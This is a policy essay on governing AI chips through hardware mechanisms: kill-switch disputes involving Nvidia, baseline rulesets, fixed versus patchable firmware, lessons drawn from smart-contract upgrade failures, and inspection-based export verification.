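Fear of remote control led to a public dispute in 2025. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks", or hidden ways into a system, in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with US export controls. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also pointed to calls in Congress for tracking on exported chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* noted that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

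Nvidia denied that evening that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote control. In early August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., went further in a company blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also rejected proposals by American policymakers to require such controls. Reber argued that a built-in control would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device that gave the government access to messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Reber called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", but he did not object to optional software that users control, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

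However, a kill switch can also be added to existing chips through a firmware update, as Petrie's 2024 licensing design would have done. Even if true, a statement that a chip has no kill switch therefore covers only its current firmware.

Some supporters of chip controls also oppose kill switches. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund argued that a ping-based location check is not a kill switch. The check could be delivered as a software update under the owner's control. It would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and could not disable it.

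The group also wrote that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, which overstates the text. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version in June under which nothing directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That wording does not prohibit kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, objected that the bill would have officials assess whether to add further mechanisms, including some that could slow or disable a chip. Even if the bill banned such mechanisms outright, Congress could later amend the ban.

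Despite the dispute, China let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, according to Reuters sources cited by the Washington Examiner. Nvidia has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In the post, Reber approved of monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. Under the policy Nvidia announced in November 2026, neoclouds outside the United States will know that they are running its Fleet Intelligence tool, but they will be required to consent to it.

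### A baseline for small clusters

The flexHEG reports describe several possible ways to give owners a stronger assurance than a company's promise. One is a baseline ruleset, a fallback that takes effect when a chip's license or current ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because it would guarantee owners some computation whatever the rule-makers decided. In the main version, owners could run anything on a sufficiently small cluster (a group of linked chips).

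The chips would enforce the limit by checking how many of them were connected and how much data could leave the group. Without a limit on outgoing data, an owner could link many small clusters and use them as one large one. Petrie and colleagues would set the maximum cluster size at about what a malicious actor could obtain anyway, since banning smaller clusters would achieve little.

Suppose the baseline allows 64 chips per cluster and a company with 10,000 chips loses its license. The company could keep running 156 separate clusters and serving existing AI models to customers, but it could not combine the clusters to train a very large model.

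A baseline would also make failed negotiations between states less damaging, because chips would fall back to limited work instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie thought states might then accept a voting system in which they had no veto. A state that disliked a new ruleset could let the old one expire and run its chips under the baseline.

The baseline is hard to set. Petrie and Aarne considered one that slows the chip down, and warned that if it were too generous, the rules would have little left to govern. A baseline that is too strict would be almost the same as having none.

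Their main objection is that nobody can patch a security flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. A regulator cannot force the repair by withholding licenses, because the baseline is what a chip runs when it has no license. An owner who benefits from the flaw can let the license lapse. Petrie and colleagues raised the same problem and called baselines technically very challenging. Aarne and Petrie expected that early flexHEGs might have to do without a baseline.

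The objection is more serious when a mistake makes the baseline too loose, because the owners who gain from the mistake have no reason to install a repair. When the baseline is too strict, owners will want the repair and will install it if the chip allows them to. Designers who are unsure of the right level should therefore lean toward strictness, although this gives owners less protection.

### Approvals that nobody can withdraw

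Some harmless work needs more than a small cluster. Petrie and colleagues suggested that authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, such as a common scientific simulation or running one AI model with specified safeguards. A chip that found a valid signature would run the approved workload on a larger cluster, without an operating license, for the rest of the chip's life.

If authorities approved the most popular models in this way, most chips that serve AI to customers might never need a license. Their owners would apply for one only to develop new models, so a government could put little pressure on them by withholding licenses.

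But Petrie and colleagues warned that irrevocable approval of a model is risky, because people may not learn how dangerous it is, or how others could misuse it, until long after its release. Suppose an authority approves a model in 2028, and in 2030 researchers find that it can seriously help criminals. The authority can order companies to stop using the model, but the chips will still run it for anyone who has a copy, even after a safer version is released.

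The authority could first issue approvals that expire, and make one permanent only after several years without trouble. But as with old smart contracts, finding no problems is weak evidence if few people were looking for them. The chips might also be near the end of their useful life by the time the approval became permanent.

The choice of signers also matters. Petrie and colleagues noted that a state able to approve its own workloads could undermine an international ruleset. The signature scheme would have to stay secure for as long as the chips were in use, because a forged approval would also be permanent.

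### Commitments for a fixed term

Owners can also limit themselves. In a binding commitment, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, an owner places its chips under a ruleset for a fixed time and cannot revoke it early. The chips can prove to others that the commitment exists. The parties can agree on the terms between themselves, without giving an outside body power over their chips.

Suppose two AI companies promise not to train above a certain size for 12 months, and each agrees to renew the promise three months before it ends. If one has not renewed by the end of the ninth month, the other has three months' warning that its rival may leave. Petrie and colleagues proposed early renewal for this reason.

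A promise about the future requires stronger hardware than a report about the past. Petrie and Aarne explained that for a report, tampering only has to leave a trace. For a promise, the enclosure must permanently disable the AI chip before its owner can get around the rule. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cared about detection could break the promise openly.

The fixed term limits how long a badly written commitment can do harm. Until the term ends, the designers must still choose between fixed and patchable enforcement code. A shorter term makes either choice less risky but makes the commitment worth less to the other side.

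### Rules about future rules

Aarne and Petrie also considered rulesets that limit what later rulesets can contain. States might accept being outvoted more readily if the rules they feared most were impossible. One such limit would forbid rules that favor or harm particular states, but Aarne and Petrie thought it would be hard to write that limit precisely enough for a chip to enforce.

A chip can count signatures and compare numbers, but it cannot judge whether a rule is fair. For example, a rule that slowed down every chip with a certain amount of memory would look neutral, even if only one country used such chips. Rice's theorem also shows that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem as a possible limit on analyzing AI workloads, and it applies equally to new firmware. Designers could avoid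 this problem by accepting only updates in a restricted form that the chip can check, but those updates could do less.

Limits on the form of a rule are easier to enforce than limits on its effect. For example, fixed code could require every operating license to work on all chips of the same model, so that a government could not single out one owner. But one of the main reasons to have licenses is to deny them to smuggled chips, and this requirement would prevent that.

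Such a restriction also has to be protected from the updates it governs. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change how the device accepts later updates, including who must sign them. If the restriction is in replaceable code, it lasts only until the approvers sign a version without it. To make it permanent, designers would have to put it in fixed code that checks every update, and any mistake in that code would be permanent too.

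### Rules that can only loosen

Aarne and Petrie thought the most feasible rule about future rules was a one-way rule, under which restrictions can be loosened but never tightened. Designers could achieve this without special code by never forcing owners to update. Owners would then install a new ruleset only if it benefited them, and they would not have to fear a later demand that their chips report to a government.

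But regulators could not add a restriction if new evidence justified one, or introduce a new mechanism such as licensing. They also could not make owners repair original firmware that failed to block everything it should.

A one-way rule is therefore best suited to a system that starts out very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagined a major incident that convinced governments that the risks of advanced AI were real but left them unsure how large. Governments would pause AI development after the incident. They might then require new chips to block every computation above a moderate size and add exceptions for types of work that proved safe. At first, the chips might run only approved models in a few data centers. AI development could later resume on them.

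Regulators could still encourage owners to update. Chips used for development could be designed to share an advanced model only with chips that prove they are running firmware with the required safeguards. Owners would need to install that firmware to get the model, but could otherwise keep the old version.

Even a strict initial threshold might turn out to be too loose. Aarne and Petrie acknowledged that better training methods could eventually make computations below it dangerous. They added that older chips without a flexHEG would cause the same problem anyway.

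### Similar promises on blockchains

Smart contract developers have given up administrator keys, restricted what administrators can change, and set dates on which administrators' powers end, with mixed results.

A developer can renounce an administrator key by transferring the role to an address that nobody controls. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its mixing contracts in 2020. This kept users' money out of reach of the attacker who captured the project's token votes in 2023, but it means nobody can replace the cryptography that the Ethereum Foundation now considers insecure. A promise not to use a key, like the Ronin team's promise in 2024 not to update its bridge again, protects users only as long as the team honors it.

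Fixed code can also limit what a vote may change. In Liquity V2, an attacker who bought enough votes could redirect a share of the revenue but could not touch deposits. The same limit prevented any vote from repairing the flaw in the Stability Pools in 2025.

Balancer's developers had a temporary power to pause pools, which had expired for the older pools before the attack of November 2025. A temporary power to upgrade would have the same weakness, because its expiry date is set at release and a flaw may be discovered after that date. By contrast, when a binding commitment on a chip expires, the restriction ends and the owner can change the rules again.

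### A limit that can move within a fixed range

Fixed code can check a number much more easily than a principle such as fairness. Petrie and Aarne suggested that changing a setting within a specified range might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. A stricter design would make values outside the range impossible, however many people signed.

Suppose AI chips stop any training run that reaches a set number of operations. The approvers start with a limit of 10^26, and fixed code accepts new limits only between 10^25 and 10^27. A government therefore cannot use the limit as a kill switch by setting it to zero. Even a thief with every signing key cannot raise it so high that it never applies. The approvers can still adjust the limit within that range in response to new evidence, without replacing any hardware.

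The range restricts only the stated limit, while other code counts the operations. If a patch made the counter record only one operation in ten, a limit of 10^27 would allow 10^28 actual operations. If the patch counted every operation ten times, the lowest possible limit would effectively fall to 10^24 actual operations. The counting code would therefore need protection as well.

The same applies to the rule on what counts as a separate run. Petrie and Aarne considered requiring a three-month delay before the results of one run could be used in another. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, they estimated that reaching 10^27 in stages would take at least 30 months. If the approvers could remove the delay, the limit on each run would be much less effective.

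The range itself may also prove wrong. Suppose training methods improve so fast that each year developers need only a third as many operations to produce a model of the same ability. To keep the same models out of reach, the approvers would have to cut the limit to a third every year. If the starting limit is R times the lowest permitted value, and the limit has to fall by a factor of g each year, the approvers reach the bottom of the range after

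ln(R) / ln(g) years.

With R = 10 and g = 3, that is 2.1 years. With R = 100 it is 4.2 years, but owners would have to accept that the limit might fall to a hundredth of its original level. The rate of improvement is invented, but a chip can easily stay in use for longer than either period.

Once the limit was as low as it could go, the approvers might add a different restriction, such as a mandatory safety test during training. Owners could fairly complain that this broke the promise in another way. If fixed code ruled out new restrictions too, regulators would have to rely on inspections or buy the chips back.

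The upper end of the range could also cause problems. If harmless training runs came to need 10^28 operations, owners and regulators might all want a higher limit but be unable to set one on existing chips. Designers could make the range move on a schedule fixed at manufacture, but they would have to predict the pace of progress over the chips' lifetime.

### Protecting owners and protecting the public

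The minimum in that range protects owners from the rule-makers, who may be able to sign updates but usually do not have the chip in hand. A minimum written into the boot ROM therefore does not depend on a strong enclosure. Owners mainly need a design they can inspect for backdoors. The maximum protects the public from owners, who do have the chip, so it does little if the enclosure fails.

A permanent minimum that is too generous endangers the public for as long as the chips last, whereas a permanent maximum that is too low deprives owners of the use of their hardware, for which a government can compensate them. This is a reason to be more cautious about permanent minimums, but only if the rule-makers are trustworthy. A permanent minimum also protects against rule-makers who are not, and money would not make up for losing that protection. Aarne and Petrie pointed out that with a baseline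 for small clusters, no authority could use the chips to censor small models everywhere.

Permanent limits on updates would matter most to chip owners in countries with no say over the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. Gomes favors safeguards on chips, under an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. If a few major powers had to approve every update, most countries would have to rely on the limits those powers could not change.

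Aarne and Petrie also proposed protections outside the chip. States could commit themselves to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, write safeguards into their laws or constitutions, and keep enforcement functions out of personal devices. Unlike fixed code, a court can decide whether a rule unfairly targets one country. But legal safeguards can be changed, possibly by the government they restrain.

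## How far the blockchain record applies to AI chips

Thefts from smart contracts show how fixed code, upgrades, approvals and delays can each fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how often each one does. A chip designer would need to know those rates before choosing between a fixed safeguard and a patchable one. Even reliable rates for contracts would need adjusting for AI chips, because the two differ in who holds them, who can see what they do and what anyone can do after a failure.

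### What a count of thefts leaves out

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 real attacks on smart contracts, of which 153, or 28%, involved upgradeable proxies. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that only 3.7% of 1.5 million contracts with published source code on eight blockchains were proxies. A simple comparison of these figures suggests that an upgradeable contract is about ten times as likely to be attacked as a fixed one.

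This calculation treats all contracts as equal, but attackers prefer the ones that hold a lot of money. If upgradeable contracts hold a share s of all the money, then they suffer

(0.28 / 0.72) · (1 − s) / s

times as many attacks per dollar as fixed contracts. If s is 10%, the ratio is 3.5 and upgradeable contracts look worse. At 28% the two kinds are level, and at 60% upgradeable contracts suffer only about a quarter as many attacks per dollar. Neither study measured s. Wang and colleagues wrote that upgrade faults typically emerge in mature contracts with established users and substantial assets, so s is probably well above 3.7%.

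Totals of money lost are also hard to interpret. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, analyzed 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026 that totaled $7.76 billion, and found that the eight largest accounted for half the losses. The Bybit theft alone made up 18% of the total. The attackers tricked signers into approving a disguised upgrade, so the comparison depends heavily on whether a researcher classes the theft as an upgrade failure or a failure of the signing process.

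Large thefts are also more likely to get into the data. Rezaei and colleagues narrowed 337 attacks to 50 by prioritizing the most costly and excluding any without a detailed public account. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their collection may lack incidents involving small sums.

Beyer warned against a similar mistake about audits. In 48% of the thefts, the victim had received at least one public audit, but most of those thefts had causes outside an audit's scope, such as stolen keys, so the figure does not mean that audits are useless. Beyer works for a security firm and has an interest in defending audits, but the reasoning is sound, and it applies to upgrades too. A theft from an upgradeable contract may have nothing to do with upgrading. Liu and colleagues found that 15 of 42 victim contracts in an earlier study were proxies whose developers could easily have installed a patch,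 but nobody did so in time.

### How often developers use the power to upgrade

Estimates of how many upgradeable contracts ever changed their code depend heavily on which contracts the researchers counted:

| Contracts examined | Number | Share that ever changed their code |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies on Ethereum (Liu and colleagues) | 32,186 | 1.8% |
| Proxies in an earlier dataset (Wang and colleagues) | 1,660 | 8.3% |
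| All upgradeable contracts found on Ethereum and BSC (Wang and colleagues) | 830,387 | 10% |
| Of these, the commonest design on Ethereum | 772,106 | 7% |
| Of these, contracts on Ethereum that follow the EIP-1822 proxy standard | 55 | 93% |

The 10% average mostly reflects one design, which makes up 93% of the contracts. Developers who follow a published proxy standard upgrade far more often, perhaps because they planned to from the start.

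A contract that has never changed its code provides no evidence about the danger of changing code, whether it survives or fails. Wang and colleagues' data on upgraded contracts don't give a usable estimate of that danger either. They collected 37 upgrade incidents and counted 83,085 upgraded contracts and 20,902 distinct upgrade chains, which works out to about one incident per 2,200 contracts or one per 565 chains. But the incidents come from more networks than the two on which they counted upgrades, and many of the contracts may have held little worth stealing.

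Liu and colleagues found that developers most often upgraded smart contracts to add or change features. A chip maker that updated a safeguard only to repair it would make fewer changes, and probably fewer mistakes. But repairs can also go wrong. Pike Finance lost about $300,000 to a flaw in April 2024, and its repair allowed a second theft of $1.6 million within days.

### Losses that never happened

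A database of thefts doesn't include flaws that were repaired before anyone exploited them. *PROMFUZZ* (2025) describes a tool that found 30 previously unknown flaws in six financial projects. Its developers reported all 30, and 24 received numbers in a public register of software flaws. The developers withheld those numbers and the projects' names because some of the flaws had not yet been repaired. If the projects repair every flaw before an attack, outsiders may never know which contracts were vulnerable.

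Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, came closest to counting averted losses. They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026, judged that emergency action could have applied in 601, and found that somebody had taken such action in 130. Their estimates of the money protected by 52 well-documented interventions total about $1.6 billion. However, these interventions were mostly pauses, freezes and changes to a blockchain's own rules, so the savings can't be credited to upgrades. The total also leaves out quiet repairs, and any such estimate involves guessing how much more the thief would have taken.

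An unadjusted comparison of their data can also be badly misleading. The 130 cases with emergency action involved an average of $58 million, compared with $4.4 million for the other 471. The first average is 13 times as large because people intervene in the biggest thefts and projects with the most money have the most reason to set up emergency powers, not because emergency action makes thefts that much larger.

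The attack on Balancer is the closest thing to a matched comparison. It drained the pools whose pause power had expired and largely spared those that could still be paused. This is good evidence for keeping a pause power, though not evidence about upgrades. Elem and Talmon concluded that a pause power should expire only after a security milestone, such as formal verification or a long bug-bounty period without critical findings.

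### The comparison that would settle it

No published study appears to compare matched groups of fixed and upgradeable contracts. A convincing one would pair contracts of the same type, age and value, with similar audits, and follow each pair from release. Researchers would have to classify each contract by whether it was upgradeable at release, regardless of whether anyone later upgraded it. Otherwise, an upgradeable contract whose team failed to make a needed repair would be counted as fixed.

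They would need to count thefts, frozen money, and the cost of moving users to a replacement. They would also need confidential records of flaws that developers repaired before anyone exploited them.

The study would have to be large. Suppose that 1% of fixed contracts suffer a serious theft each year and that upgradeability halves the rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 contracts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year using the usual statistical test. There may not be that many comparable contracts that hold enough money to attract serious attackers.

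Copies of the same code would make better pairs. Liquity V2 would supply one pair, since other teams had copied its code into systems they could change. With enough pairs, researchers could compare how long the same flaw stayed open and what it cost in fixed and changeable systems.

### What changes when the code is on a chip

Even that study would only give a rate for contracts. To see how the differences between contracts and chips affect the choice, let f be the chance that a fixed safeguard fails seriously during a chip's life. Let q be the chance that a repair would reach the chip in time to prevent the failure, and u the chance that the power to update causes an equally serious failure of its own, through a mistake or misuse. Patching is then the better choice when

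f · q > u.

Suppose f is 30% and u is 5%. If q is 50%, f · q is 15%, well above u, so patching is better. If q is 10%, f · q is 3%, which is below u, so a fixed design is better. These numbers are invented, but most of the differences between contracts and chips change q or u.

A chip's owner has physical possession of it, may want its safeguard to fail, and can decline a repair. This lowers q unless the chip needs a license that expires. Possession affects u less, because someone who steals a chip maker's signing key still needs owners to install the false firmware. Owners who wanted to escape the safeguard would install it, but honest owners would have no reason to. On balance, possession favors making code immutable, especially the code that decides which updates to accept.

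Someone who has the chip can also physically tamper with it, and neither approach prevents this. O'Gara and colleagues listed protection against physical tampering as an open challenge in a report that grew out of an August 2024 workshop that included hardware-security researchers.

Smart contract upgrades are public, but an AI chip can sit in an unknown building with no network connection. A harmful update to the chip could go unseen for years, which raises u, and a repair might never reach it, which lowers q. Both effects favor fixed controls over patchable ones, though attestation and expiring licenses reduce these effects.

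Liquity's depositors could leave its flawed contracts, but if nobody can patch a chip, its owner and regulator have to live with a known flaw until the owner replaces the hardware. This difference favors patching, although owners who cannot leave also have more reason to want permanent limits on future updates.

Blockchain communities have sometimes reversed thefts, as Ethereum's did in 2016 after an attack on an investment fund called The DAO. In 2025, operators of the Sui blockchain froze $162 million in stolen money and recovered it after a vote with 90.9% of the voting power in favor. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could freeze funds and another 19 could have added that ability with fairly small changes. Loss figures that subtract recovered money therefore make fixed contracts look safer than they would have been without such interventions.

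Nobody can reverse a completed training run in this way. It produces a file that the developer can copy, and a government that orders the file deleted cannot easily be sure that no copies remain. An irreversible failure is equally bad whether an old flaw or a faulty update caused it, so this difference does not directly favor either fixed or patchable controls. But it means that a repair must arrive before the run ends. There may be time, since a large run can last weeks or months, while attackers emptied Euler in four minutes.

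A repair will come in time only if somebody notices the problem. Even the theft of about $625 million from Ronin's bridge in March 2022 went undetected for six days, and a chip's owner would have no reason to report a disabled safeguard. This could lower q more than any other difference between blockchains and chips, which favors fixed controls and extensive testing before release. Regulators could raise q by paying independent researchers to look for flaws in chips they own.

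The strongest reason to patch is that the rules for AI chips will probably need to change, even if they are coded correctly. Many blockchain contracts, by contrast, do one fairly stable job, such as lending or exchanging tokens. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that researchers cannot anticipate every policy use of these mechanisms, or whether those uses will be desirable, so they put a high value on flexibility. If f includes the chance that a rule becomes outdated, it could be close to 100% for a limit on training. People can also see that a rule is outdated without catching anyone breaking it, so q is higher than for a hidden flaw. For such rules, patching is the better choice unless u is very large. The case for making signature-checking code immutable is much stronger, because its purpose hardly changes.

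### The case for software and inspections

Some critics doubt that governments should rely on controls in chips, whether fixed or patchable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It cites developers who adapt their methods, gaps in enforcement and a grey market growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. It adds that smaller models, which developers do not necessarily build with the most advanced chips, are becoming more valuable.

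Supporters of hardware controls accept part of this. O'Gara and colleagues expected governments to want several layers of defense even if the hardware worked well. They also thought reliable location reports could benefit buyers by letting the United States keep selling chips to countries it might otherwise add to its export controls. But they thought governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing existing controls.

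Location checks have drawn more specific objections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

The feasibility objection looks weaker now that Nvidia's monitoring tool is widely used, although customers have so far run it voluntarily. The context objection is harder to answer, since even a correct address does not show who is using a chip or for what. Supporters reply that a check only has to show investigators where to look. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that the US export-control agency has "no reliable way" to know where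 chips end up after the initial export.

A location check does not need a new function in silicon. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that checks based on signal delay could run purely in software and were feasible in the near future and relatively cheap. Software is easier to correct than silicon, but it gives less protection against an owner who controls the machine.

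Governments could also rely more on inspections. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar lists checks that governments could introduce within about a year. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips from the owner's list instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips in a data center were missing, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need a sample of 299 for the same chance. These sample sizes hardly depend on the size of the data center, so inspecting a very large one need not take much longer.

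The difficulty is the number of sites. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the export-control agency's resources "extremely constrained". CSET judged remote checks more cost-effective than inspections and better able to keep up with a growing number of chips.

Investigators have also tracked chips without relying on any function of the chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. This method requires no cooperation from the owner and adds no permanent code to the chip. But it covers only selected shipments, and a smuggler who finds the device can throw it away.

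*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions, and whether trust in American technology would survive such controls. Location checks hardly need to substitute for that enforcement, because a false alarm leads to an inspection, and inspectors can resolve it by finding the chip.

Limits on training are harder to enforce this way, because inspectors can count chips but cannot see what the chips have computed. They would need records that the owner could not falsify, which probably requires a protected function in the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues argued that research on such functions has to begin before anyone is sure they are needed, because new hardware takes a long time to reach the market.
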